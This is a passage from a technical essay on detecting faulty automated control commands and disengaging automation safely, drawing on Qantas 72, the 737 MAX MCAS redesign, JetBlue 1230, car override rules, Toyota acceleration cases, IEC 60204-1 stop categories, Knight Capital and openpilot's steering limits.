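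Comparing the sensors' readings with the aircraft's speed might have revealed this fault, which comparing the sensors with one another could not. In level flight, a slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight. An angle that stays constant while the speed falls steadily is therefore suspicious, however many sensors show it. The check must allow for weight, flap position and manoeuvres, so it would need a wider threshold than a comparison of two identical sensors.

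#### Qantas 72: a spike at the wrong moment

On 7 October 2008, seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down twice without a command from its crew. The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the fault to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight control computers with airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. The unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. Some of its angle-of-attack spikes reached about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees. The ATSB found that the unit had sometimes attached the label for one quantity to the data for another.

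The flight control computers had a filter for such errors. It worked roughly like this:

1. The computers compared each of the three angle-of-attack values with the middle one. A value that differed by too much for more than one second led them to ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. For controlling the aircraft, they normally used the average of the first two values.
3. If either of those two values suddenly departed from the middle one, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
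4. After 1.2 seconds, they went back to the current values.

A single short spike caused no trouble because it ended before the computers read the current values again. But the computers accepted a second spike if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Neither spike lasted long enough to meet the one-second rule in the first step. On Flight 72, the computers treated the false angle as a sign of an approaching stall and pushed the nose down.

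The filter's designers had evidently considered spikes and steady errors, but had not protected against two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Taking the middle of the three readings would have rejected a spike in any one of them, whatever its timing. Averaging, however, combined sensors on opposite sides of the nose, which cancelled some of the effect of sideslip. Airbus changed the filter after the accident.

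The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down caused by this weakness in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, so ordinary service was very unlikely to reveal the flaw before the accident. An engineer could have found it by analysis, by asking which value the computer would use at the end of each time limit. Engineers can examine every monitor with a persistence time in the same way, by asking which value controls the machine while the monitor waits and which one controls it afterwards.

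### Detecting a control surface that oscillates

An actuator can also make a control surface swing back and forth without a command from the computer. Some of these oscillations are too small for the crew to notice but strong enough to damage the aircraft's structure, especially if they match a frequency at which the structure naturally vibrates.

The Airbus engineer Philippe Goupil described a detector for this fault in *Oscillatory failure case detection in the A380 electrical flight control system by analytical redundancy* (2010). "Analytical redundancy" means using a calculation in place of an additional sensor. The flight control computer uses a model of the hydraulic actuator to predict the surface's position from the command, then subtracts the prediction from the measured position.

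The computer filters this residual into frequency bands and counts how often it crosses a positive threshold and then a negative one. It confirms the fault after a set number of these alternating crossings. The count excludes a steady offset, which stays on one side of zero, and a single jolt, which does not repeat.

Goupil distinguishes between an oscillation that adds to the surface's normal movement, which Airbus calls a liquid failure, and one that replaces it, called a solid failure. In a solid failure, the surface no longer follows its commands, so the residual contains the missing normal movement as well as the oscillation, and it swings around the negative of the predicted position. The detector therefore counts crossings around that value too.

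When a monitor counts oscillations, its persistence time depends on the fault's frequency. Three complete swings take 1.5 seconds at two swings a second, but 6 seconds at one swing every two seconds. This suits structural loads, which depend largely on how often and how strongly the surface moves.

A monitor that catches smaller oscillations gives earlier warnings and also allows engineers to build a lighter aircraft. The structure has to be strong enough to withstand any oscillation that the monitor would miss.

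The model is approximate, however. The air's force on the surface and the hydraulic pressure change during flight, which causes prediction errors, so engineers can't set the threshold as low as they might like. The same kind of detector could monitor an actuator that receives its commands from a neural network, but it would accept a wrong command that the actuator carried out correctly, so catching wrong commands takes a different kind of monitor.

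### JetBlue 1230: what investigators know so far

On 30 October 2025, redundant computers did not prevent JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320, from pitching down by itself. According to the NTSB's account, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft was flying from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, so turbulence is an unlikely explanation. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

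The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, according to the FAA. The aircraft had two elevator aileron computers, and BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the movement "likely occurred" during a switchover between them. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue told the FAA that the second computer was faulty and had caused the pitch-down.

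These details suggest a monitor may have detected the fault and handed control to the healthy computer, but the published facts don't establish the order of events. The switchover might also have contributed to the problem. A monitor can limit a faulty movement without making it harmless. The drop of about 100 feet was trivial for an airliner in cruise, but a sudden change of pitch can throw unbelted people into the ceiling.

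On 28 November, EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA estimated that its directive covered 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States and that about 550 of them might need the change. In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency directive with a permanent one that also allows other suitable versions of the computer.

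#### The suspected role of radiation

The evidence for radiation comes mainly from Airbus. Its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines on the day of the emergency directives, says that the investigation found a vulnerability in the computer with L104 software "in case of exposure to solar flares". It adds that earlier versions of the software for the same hardware were not affected. This does not prove that a solar flare, or any other radiation, upset the computer on Flight 1230.

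The official documents are more cautious. The NTSB says that Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC [elevator aileron computer] software design as a possible contributing factor". Neither the FAA's directive nor EASA's mentions radiation. There was also no solar proton storm at the time, as described in the first section, which counts against a flare.

After Qantas 72, the ATSB similarly considered whether a particle had upset the faulty air data unit, but it found too little evidence to decide. A flipped bit usually leaves no physical damage, and restarting the computer may erase it, so investigators can rarely confirm one afterwards unless the software has recorded it.

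Daniels, who helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, describes how software can catch and record such errors. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted so that a fault forcing all three memory locations to the same pattern would still produce a mismatch. When one copy disagreed, the software restored it from the others and added to a count in permanent memory. This protected values in memory, while the system's multiple channels remained the main defence against particle strikes.

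Airliners also use memory that corrects flipped bits, but Daniels points out that this does not protect values inside the processor. He guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose critical data had too little protection. This would fit Airbus's statement that only L104 is vulnerable, but so would other design errors, and Airbus has not published the details.

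The NTSB had the elevator aileron computers examined at Thales, their manufacturer, in Châtellerault, France. It sent other components to their manufacturers for testing and possible data recovery. It later brought in Germany's accident investigation bureau, with the equipment maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as the bureau's technical adviser. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the agency's records, still listed case ENG26LA004 as ongoing in August 2026 and gave no examination results or probable cause.

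## How to switch the automation off safely

If no monitor stops a faulty control input, the operator has to. Most machines offer several ways to do this, and some disable more than others. The cutout on Ethiopian Airlines 302 stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the thumb switches the captain needed to trim the tail back. Ideally, an operator would remove only the faulty command, but choosing a more selective switch requires knowing more about the fault.

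### What each means takes away

| Means | What it removes | What useful function goes with it | Can the automation return by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override by hand or foot | Nothing; the operator outweighs or interrupts the command | None, but it keeps the operator busy | Yes, often as soon as the operator lets go |
| Disconnecting a mode | The commands of one automatic function | Whatever that function was doing, such as holding altitude | Usually not, but a different function may start to act |
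| Cutout at the actuator | Every command that passes through the switch | Any powered manual control that uses the same path | Not while the switch stays off |
| Removing power | Everything on the circuit | Displays, warnings, power assistance or holding force | Possibly, when the power returns and the system restarts |
| Emergency stop | Powered movement of a whole machine or area | Sometimes the ability to hold a load or free a trapped person | Not in a properly designed machine, until someone resets and restarts it |

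An override is the fastest of these methods because it needs no diagnosis. According to the directive that ended the 737 MAX's grounding (FAA, 2022), the pilots' thumb switches always take priority over trim commands from the computers. But the original MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, so the pilot had to keep overriding it for as long as the fault lasted.

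Disconnecting a mode works well when the operator knows which function is at fault, but it can also allow another function to activate. On the original MAX, for example, MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Two commenters on the FAA's proposed directive therefore wanted the procedure for an MCAS failure to include extending the flaps. The FAA declined, partly because extending them at high speed could damage them and make the aircraft harder to control.

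Pulling a circuit breaker removes power from one system, and several pilots' unions wanted a procedure for silencing a false stick shaker this way. They were right that it is distracting, since the stick shaker ran throughout the Denpasar flight. The FAA also refused this request. Circuit breakers are poor emergency controls because pilots have to search for the right one, not every pilot can conveniently reach them from a normal seated position, and pulling the wrong one may create another hazard.

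### The runaway-stabilizer checklist before and after the redesign

The 737's checklist for a runaway stabilizer starts with the gentlest step and moves to stronger ones only if the stabilizer keeps moving. The older version below comes from a blog's copy, *RUNAWAY STABILIZER*, and agrees with the NTSB's short summary. The newer version comes from the FAA's directive.

| Stage | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
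|---|---|---|
| When to start | The tail moves continuously without a command | The tail moves without a command, either continuously or "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions" |
| Hold | Hold the column firmly | The same |
| Disconnect | Disengage the autopilot, control pitch with the column and electric trim as needed, then disengage the autothrottle | Disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle |
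| Stabilise | No separate step | Control pitch and airspeed with the column and thrust levers, and use electric trim to reduce the force on the column |
| Check | If the runaway has stopped, end the procedure | The same, leaving the autopilot and autothrottle off |
| Cut out | If it continues, move both cutout switches to CUTOUT | The same |
| Hold the wheel | If it still continues, grasp and hold the trim wheel | The same |
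| Trim by hand | Turn the wheel, anticipating changes in trim | The same, with both pilots turning if necessary and at a lower speed if the wheel is heavy |

Holding the column keeps the nose from pitching up or down as the stabilizer moves. Disengaging the autopilot ends the fault if the autopilot was causing it. Disengaging the autothrottle leaves thrust where the pilots set it, which matters because changing thrust also raises or lowers the nose. Grasping the trim wheel is a last resort in case the switches fail to stop the motor.

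A temporary version came between these two. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) made it mandatory on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, and described it as an interim action. It added a note that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and that pilots could use electric trim to neutralise the force on the column before using the cutout. The Ethiopian crash happened while this version was in force.

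#### Why the starting condition changed

The original MCAS moved the tail in pulses, so a crew that read the old condition literally could reasonably have decided that the checklist did not apply.

The checklist's test for whether the runaway had stopped had a similar weakness, because a crew could have mistaken a pause between pulses for the end of the fault. Disengaging the autopilot could not have stopped the runaway either, because MCAS worked only in manual flight.

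The revised condition covers pulses as well as a single movement that is too large or in the wrong direction. But it requires more judgement, because a pilot has to know what movement would be appropriate. When the stick shaker is warning of a stall, nose-down trim may look entirely appropriate, since pilots lower the nose to recover from a stall. The new wording would therefore have helped the Lion Air crew most if they had already decided that the stall warning was false.

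#### Why the force should go before the cutout

The cutout stops the stabilizer but leaves it out of position, so a pilot who was pulling on a heavy column has to keep pulling. It also disables the electric motor, which is the quickest way to move the stabilizer back. If the pilot first trims until the column is light, the aircraft will stay roughly level after the cutout, and both pilots will have their hands free.

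On the original MAX, the best time for one pilot to use the cutout was while the other was still trimming, or immediately afterwards, before MCAS could start again.

Pilots cannot always trim first. If the fault is in the motor or the thumb switches, electric trim may do nothing or make matters worse, so the pilots have to use the cutout switches at once and accept whatever position the tail has reached. The redesigned checklist puts trimming before the cutout but does not require pilots to wait until the control column feels light before using the cutout switches.

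#### Why speed makes the wheel heavy

The trim wheel turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer, and the air pushes back on the stabilizer as it moves. At a given tail setting, this load grows roughly with dynamic pressure:

*q* = ½*ρv*²

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* is the aircraft's speed through it. Because the speed is squared, *q* is about 2.1 times as high at 365 knots, around the speed at which the Ethiopian crew tried the wheel, as it is at 250 knots.

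When the tail is out of trim nose-down, the pilots pull on the column to raise the elevator, and the air pressing on the raised elevator makes the stabilizer harder to tilt back with the trim wheel. If they relax the pull, the wheel becomes easier to turn but the nose drops. Some pilots describe getting around this by raising the nose well above the horizon, then easing the column forward and turning the wheel while the load on it is low. A crew close to the ground may not have enough height to try this.

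Turning the trim wheel by hand is slow even when it takes little force. One commenter on the FAA's proposal said the wheel must turn 15 times to move the tail one degree. At that rate, the Ethiopian crew would have needed about 35 turns to return the tail to its position before MCAS began.

The FAA concludes that the trim wheel was hard to turn on the Ethiopian flight because the tail was badly out of trim and the aircraft was flying too fast. It measured how much force a range of men and women could apply, and flight-tested the wheel at speeds up to the aircraft's operating limit. It found that turning the wheel did not require exceptional strength, even with the tail further out of trim than any failure of the new MCAS could leave it. The Ethiopian aircraft was flying above that speed limit, so these tests do not show that its crew could have turned the wheel.

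Slowing down helps, so the new checklist has pilots use the thrust levers early, but it is harder to do with the tail out of trim. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warns that the control forces from a nose-down trim fault could make it difficult to slow an aircraft or prepare it for landing. On the 737, reducing thrust also lowers the nose because the engines hang below the wing. Pilots who can still trim electrically should do so before reducing thrust much. If they can't, they have to reduce it gradually while holding the nose up.

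#### Why the switches must stay off

The cutout disconnects the automation from the tail but does not fix the fault. The NTSB found that on both flights whose crews restored the connection, the automatic nose-down trim returned because the sensor reading was still wrong. The interim checklist included an instruction to leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight, and the current checklist has no step for moving them back.

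The Ethiopian crew probably reconnected to get the electric trim back, which is understandable. A rule against reconnecting is much easier to follow if the pilots have trimmed the aircraft before the cutout. If they haven't, they are left with a heavy column and a hand wheel they may not be able to turn.

In the redesigned software, a sensor disagreement switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight, even if the readings later agree. Engineers call this latching. It prevents an intermittent fault from repeatedly switching a function on and off, but it also keeps the function off when it may have recovered.

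### What the two cutout switches do

Both the earlier 737s and the MAX have two cutout switches side by side behind the thrust levers. On the earlier aircraft, the switch labelled "auto" disconnects the computers' trim commands, and the one labelled "main" disconnects the pilots' thumb switches. On the MAX, Boeing wired the two in series as a primary and a backup, so either one stops all electric trim.

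A pilot of an earlier 737 can therefore stop the computers' inputs and still use the thumb switches. Many commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted the MAX to work the same way. Some also asked for a dedicated switch to turn off only MCAS.

Boeing made little use of the older arrangement in its checklists. It told crews to move both switches, so a crew that followed the checklist lost electric trim on either aircraft. A good argument for this is that pilots don't have to work out whether a computer or a thumb switch is causing the runaway, since a wrong guess would let it continue.

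In the older design, but not in the MAX, a crew that had moved both switches could restore the pilots' electric trim and leave the computers disconnected. On the Ethiopian flight, that would have given the captain electric trim without MCAS. No checklist told pilots to do this, and they would have had to be sure that the thumb switches were not the cause.

The FAA judged a change unnecessary because the new software automatically switches off MCAS when it detects a failure, which leaves the thumb switches working. That answers the objection for failures the software detects. If it misses one, the crew still has to give up electric trim, and safety then depends on the new limits on how far out of trim the tail can get.

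The cutout switches have no light of their own on the redesigned aircraft. If the computer later tries to trim and the motor doesn't respond, a general caution and the "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light come on. A crew that doesn't expect this could mistake the result of using the switches for a new fault.

### Overriding a car

UN Regulation No. 79 requires that a driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. For lane-keeping systems, the force needed at the steering wheel to do this must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, also requires that the driver be able to override systems that combine steering and speed control. European countries, Japan and many others apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not.

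Steering assistance can resume after a driver overrides it. This is convenient when the driver has swerved around a pothole, but it also lets a faulty system steer the wrong way again. A driver who has corrected the same steering error twice has good reason to switch the function off.

Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking. Manufacturers can let any clear action do this, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or operating the indicator. The car may also have an off switch, but the system has to come back on the next time the driver starts the car. This is the opposite of the rule for the 737's cutout. A driver who forgets to turn emergency braking back on could lose its protection for years, and regulators consider that the greater danger. However, a driver whose car brakes for no reason has to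 turn the system off on every journey.

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver need not watch the road. The driver can still take over by steering, but must do so firmly enough that an accidental knock on the wheel wouldn't disengage the system. The regulation also allows the car to weaken or suppress the driver's action if it detects that the action would cause an imminent collision. This could save a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel. But if the car detects an obstacle that isn't there, it could also resist a correct manoeuvre.

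An override is most dependable when the driver's hand or foot acts directly on the machinery. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, turning the steering wheel only sends another command to a computer. If that computer is at fault, the override may fail along with the automation.

#### Toyota's stop button and brake override

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty highway patrol officer, was driving a Lexus ES 350 near San Diego when it accelerated out of control. He and three members of his family died. Investigators concluded that a floor mat meant for another model had most likely trapped the accelerator pedal. Over the following months Toyota, which owns Lexus, recalled millions of vehicles for pedals that could catch on mats or stick.

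Saylor's car had a start-stop button instead of a key. To switch off the engine while the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for about three seconds. At 160 kilometres per hour, a car covers more than 130 metres in that time. The delay prevents someone from stopping the engine by brushing against the button. But a driver in an emergency is likely to jab at the button several times, and in Saylor's car this did nothing. The car was also on loan from a dealer, so Saylor had little chance to learn how the button worked. In 2011, NHTSA proposed a standard press of half a second for all such buttons.

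Shifting into neutral would have been a better choice, if the driver thought of it. It disconnects the engine from the wheels but leaves the power steering and brake assistance working. Stopping the engine removes the power source for both. The brakes alone can usually overpower an engine, but only if the driver presses hard and continuously. With the throttle wide open, the engine no longer replenishes the vacuum that assists the brakes. A driver who pumps the pedal uses up the remaining vacuum and then needs several times the normal force.

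Toyota added a brake-over-throttle function to many of the recalled models and to its new cars. If the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is down, the computer reduces the engine to idle. This works well for a trapped pedal because drivers brake without being told to and don't have to diagnose the fault. It can't help a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake. NHTSA studied data recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration, and more than half showed no braking.

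Many owners suspected the electronic throttle, so NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine it. The engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no evidence of an electronic fault causing the large throttle openings in the serious cases. They did find tin whiskers, hair-thin growths of metal that can cause short circuits, in the pedal sensor of a car whose owner had complained. Two such faults, with the right resistance and in the right order, could in theory have opened the throttle without triggering a fault code. The engineers found no sign in the warranty data that this had happened, but they said they had not proved an electronic cause impossible.

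In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had testified that the failure of one software task could leave the throttle open and disable safeguards. The verdict does not prove that this happened in the crash. But his argument still applies to any software override, which offers little protection against a fault in the computer that runs it.

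### When cutting the power is dangerous

A factory machine has a red emergency stop button, and it seems obvious that pressing it should cut the power. Often it should not, or not immediately. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the actuators afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
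|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or a mechanical brake stops it | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On | No |

Designers assess the risks to choose between categories 0 and 1 for the emergency stop. Category 0 depends on very little, so it suits a machine that stops quickly by itself. But a heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes after the power goes off, although its motor could have stopped it in seconds, and an electromagnet drops its load when it loses power.

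A vertical robot arm can fall. Suppose that its motor was holding it up and that the mechanical brake takes 0.2 seconds to grip. If nothing else holds the arm, it drops by

½ × 9.81 × 0.2² ≈ 0.2 metres

and is moving at about 2 metres a second when the brake engages. That is enough to crush the hand of someone reaching in to help. With a category 1 stop, the motor supports the arm until the brake has gripped.

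A Category 1 stop may fail when the control system is faulty, because that system may be in charge of the controlled stop. Designers can add an independent timer that removes the power after, say, one second, whether or not the machine has slowed. A Category 2 stop is unsuitable for an emergency because the actuators keep their power, so a faulty command could set the machine moving again.

The standard also separates resetting from restarting. The button stays in once pressed, and pulling it out permits a restart, but a person still has to start the machine with a different control. This prevents the automation from moving again while someone is still inside the guard.

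In a chemical plant, the safe position differs from valve to valve. If the power fails, a cooling valve may need to spring open and a catalyst valve to spring shut. Cutting power to a whole plant is therefore safe only if engineers have decided in advance whether each valve should open or close.

### Removing the wrong part

Removing software before finding the source of a fault can make the failure worse. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new order-routing code, which a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new code activated an old, unused function that sent orders continuously. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function on those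 servers too. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped the orders whichever code was at fault, much as the two cutout switches stop electric trim whatever is commanding it.

### A general order of actions

The same order of actions suits most machines, whether a written rule or a neural network produced the faulty command:

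1. **Stabilise the machine.** Override the movement and bring the machine close to a state that it can hold without much effort. Skip this step if the control is moving faster than you can correct it, or if someone is in its path.
2. **Remove the right authority.** Use the most selective means that is certain to include the source. If the source is unclear, disconnect at the actuator, provided that the machine can be held safely without it.
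3. **Confirm that the movement has stopped.** Watch the control itself, because a light or a message may show only that the computer has accepted a command. Keep watching for longer than the fault's usual pause.
4. **Keep it off.** Don't reconnect the automation to see whether it has recovered, unless losing it has become more dangerous than the fault.
5. **Continue in the degraded mode.** Work out what else has gone with the automation, and plan the rest of the journey or shift around it.

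The third step would have been awkward on the original MAX, because a crew had to watch for longer than MCAS's five-second pause to know that a disconnection had worked. Operators of an unfamiliar system won't know how long it pauses, but they can use the longest pause they have seen so far as the minimum time to watch.

The fourth step is hardest to apply when the automation does something essential, as in a car with purely electronic steering. Such a machine needs a backup that takes over automatically, because its operator cannot safely leave the control disconnected.

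Flying in the degraded mode takes extra planning. For a 737 MAX without electric trim, the FAA's procedure calls for landing with the flaps at 15 degrees, at 10 knots above the usual reference speed for that setting. The pilots can't use the autopilot, and they prepare the aircraft for landing early so that they have time to trim by hand. If they have to abandon the landing, they add thrust slowly, because a sudden increase could raise the nose faster than they can trim against it. A driver whose car has steered wrongly can simply stop somewhere safe and have the car inspected.

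## Limiting what a faulty command can do

Switching off automation always takes an operator some time, and the control may move too far before they finish. Designers can limit how far the automation can move the control, so that the machine stays controllable even if nobody notices the fault. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA required Boeing to meet this standard for the stabilizer.

### Why the crew's speed should not matter

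The FAA requires that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The pilots still have to fly the aircraft, and they may have to pull on the column and retrim. But they should be able to take several minutes to find the right checklist, as the Denpasar crew did, without losing control.

Boeing's original safety case depended on how far MCAS could move the tail before a pilot responded. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, sets out the calculation. Boeing allowed a pilot one second to recognise a false activation and three to respond. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the tail 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The panel found no studies to support these times. It traced the three-second figure back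 several decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

Let *X* be the furthest the automation can move a control before the crew can no longer recover, *r* the rate of movement, and *L* the limit on total movement. If nobody corrects the fault, then

time budget = *X* ÷ *r*, if *L* is greater than *X*

no deadline, if *L* is less than *X*

A slower rate of movement gives pilots more time to respond, but only a limit on total movement can remove the deadline altogether. More broadly, the panel advised building protections into aircraft systems and relying less on pilots to respond to emergencies, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

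### Range and rate

A range limit caps how far a single command can move the control. The Lion Air accident report, as quoted by Satcom Guru, says that MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees when Boeing first assessed its hazards in 2012. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, and kept it at 0.65 degrees at high speed. The tail has to move further at low speed because the air pushes on it less. If the force grows with the square of the speed, halving the speed requires four times the movement, which is roughly the ratio between the two limits.

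Boeing did not test in the simulator a false activation that ran to the full 2.5 degrees. It reasoned that MCAS would not get that far at low speed in the three seconds a pilot was expected to take to react. Because Boeing relied on the pilot's reaction to limit the movement, quadrupling MCAS's actual limit seemed to make no difference to safety.

The change also received little scrutiny. Bellamy (2019) reports that the low-speed values went into a lookup table during flight testing, and that Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new because a military tanker based on the 767 already had it.

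A range limit can also become too wide when conditions change, as they did when the Ethiopian aircraft accelerated with its tail already out of trim.

Limiting how fast a command can move the tail gives the crew more time to respond. With the flaps up, the 737's autopilot trims at 0.09 degrees a second, the pilots' thumb switches at 0.2 and MCAS at 0.27. Moving the tail by one degree therefore takes the autopilot about 11 seconds, the thumb switches 5 and MCAS just under 4. To show that the MAX remained controllable when out of trim, Boeing used three seconds of movement at the thumb-switch rate, or 0.6 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that a failure could move the tail at the faster MCAS rate, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds. However, MCAS probably couldn't have been as slow as the autopilot, because it has to act while a pilot is pulling the nose up.

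### One activation and a limit on the total

The original MCAS had no limit on its total movement because, as the FAA explains, each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount wherever it already was. The redesigned software works like this:

1. MCAS activates only if the angle-of-attack reading rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are already up and a pilot is flying by hand.
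2. It can then move the tail nose-down by at most 2.5 degrees in total, and by less at high speed. If the pilot uses the thumb switches, MCAS pauses. Afterwards it can use only what remains of its allowance.
3. It cannot activate again until the reading has fallen well below the threshold. Releasing the thumb switch no longer resets it.
4. When the reading falls, MCAS reverses only the movement it has made since the pilot last trimmed, so it does not undo the pilot's correction.

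The first rule alone would probably have kept MCAS inactive on the two Lion Air flights and the Ethiopian flight. On each, the false reading was already high before the crew retracted the flaps, so it would not have crossed the threshold afterwards.

The other rules matter for a fault that begins later. Suppose a false high reading starts while the flaps are up, and comparing the two sensors doesn't catch it, perhaps because both are wrong. Each time MCAS trims 2.5 degrees nose-down, the pilot waits for it to finish and then trims back 1.5 degrees.

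| Cycle | Old rule: furthest out of trim | Old rule: after the pilot's correction | New rule: furthest out of trim | New rule: after the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 degrees | 1 degree | 2.5 degrees | 1 degree |
| 2 | 3.5 degrees | 2 degrees | No second activation | 1 degree or less |
| 3 | 4.5 degrees | 3 degrees | No third activation | 1 degree or less |
| 4 | 5.5 degrees | 4 degrees | No fourth activation | 1 degree or less |

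Suppose that the pilots cannot hold the aircraft level once the tail is more than 4 degrees out of trim. Under the old rule, a full cycle takes about 22 seconds: 9.3 for MCAS to move the tail, 7.5 for the pilot to trim back and 5 before MCAS starts again. The tail passes 4 degrees during the third activation, about 51 seconds after the fault begins. Under the new rule, the tail never goes beyond 2.5 degrees, however long the pilots take to respond.

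The 4-degree figure is invented, but a simulator test after the Lion Air crash suggests it is realistic. According to the accident report, quoted by Satcom Guru, one participant called the column force "too heavy" after two full activations, totaling 5 degrees, with no correction in between.

Even after a single activation, participants in the same test needed significant force to hold the column. The redesign doesn't prevent this if a false reading gets through, but a pilot who trims the force away will not have to do it again while the reading stays high.

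If a damaged sensor's reading swings between high and low, the computer could still treat each swing as a new event and let MCAS move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees. Boeing therefore added a maximum command limit. The computer stores the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates and compares it with the current position. If the difference reaches a set value, the computer shuts down MCAS and the Speed Trim System for the rest of the flight.

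The FAA says this limit leaves enough elevator movement for the crew to hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim switches or the cutout, but the FAA does not give the limit in degrees. The remembered position resets after one continuous minute on autopilot or five continuous minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. The effects of a fault that returned at longer intervals could therefore build up again, but the crew would have minutes to retrim in between.

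The FAA expects the other changes to stop a fault first, so that the maximum command limit never operates. Its independent review board tried the redesign in Boeing's engineering simulator and found it safe, provided that several items were completed. Boeing and the FAA then completed them.

### Stopping the trim when the pilot pulls back

Another kind of limit depends on the operator's own movement. On earlier 737s, switches connected to the control column stop the electric trim when the pilot moves the column against the trim. Boeing calls this the column cutout. It is separate from the two cutout switches behind the thrust levers, and pilots don't have to decide to use it.

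If the stabilizer runs away nose-down, the pilot pulls back on the column to hold the nose up. Once the column has moved far enough, a switch interrupts the nose-down trim. In an example from Satcom Guru, a switch set at half of the column's travel leaves the pilot the other half for manoeuvring, whether the stabilizer moves quickly or slowly. The trim can start again if the pilot relaxes the column, so the crew still has to find and disconnect the source.

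MCAS is meant to make the column heavier when a pilot pulls the aircraft towards a stall, so it has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling back. The column cutout switch would have blocked that trim, so Boeing had MCAS bypass the switch for backward movement of the column.

This removed a protection that Boeing's assumptions about pilot reaction times relied on. Pilots of Boeing's earlier airliners could stop a nose-down runaway just by pulling back on the column, but MAX pilots also had to trim. The captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back almost at once but took far longer to trim. An active column cutout might well have stopped the first nose-down movement much earlier, depending on how far he pulled.

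Peter Lemme, who writes Satcom Guru, argues that bypassing the column cutout switch should by itself have required Boeing to use two sensors and two processors. He notes that the speed trim systems on the Boeing 757 and 747-400 have duplicate sensors and processors even though they keep the cutout. The argument is persuasive because Boeing gave MCAS more authority than ordinary speed trim and removed the cutout that had made a single sensor tolerable.

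The redesigned software contains its own version of the column cutout. One processor in each flight control computer blocks a trim command from the other if the command opposes the elevator by more than a set amount. Boeing made this threshold wider than that of the mechanical switches, so the software acts only if a switch fails.

MCAS still bypasses both versions of the column cutout when it trims nose-down. The FAA describes a new check that permits the bypass only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, which makes a processor fault less likely to trigger the bypass at other times. While MCAS is active, the aircraft relies on the sensor comparison and the limits on total stabilizer movement instead of the column cutout.

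### Steering limits in openpilot

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes a car under the driver's supervision. Its documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

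A separate device called the panda connects the driving software to the car and enforces limits on the commands. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, the panda passes on control messages only while the driver has cruise control switched on, and pressing the brake must always stop them immediately. The steering system's manufacturer usually also sets its own torque limit for assistance commands. Because the panda checks the commands themselves, it can enforce its limits regardless of how the driving software produced them.

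The steering and speed limits follow two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. The documentation says that, at the steering limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be

*a* = 2 × 1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

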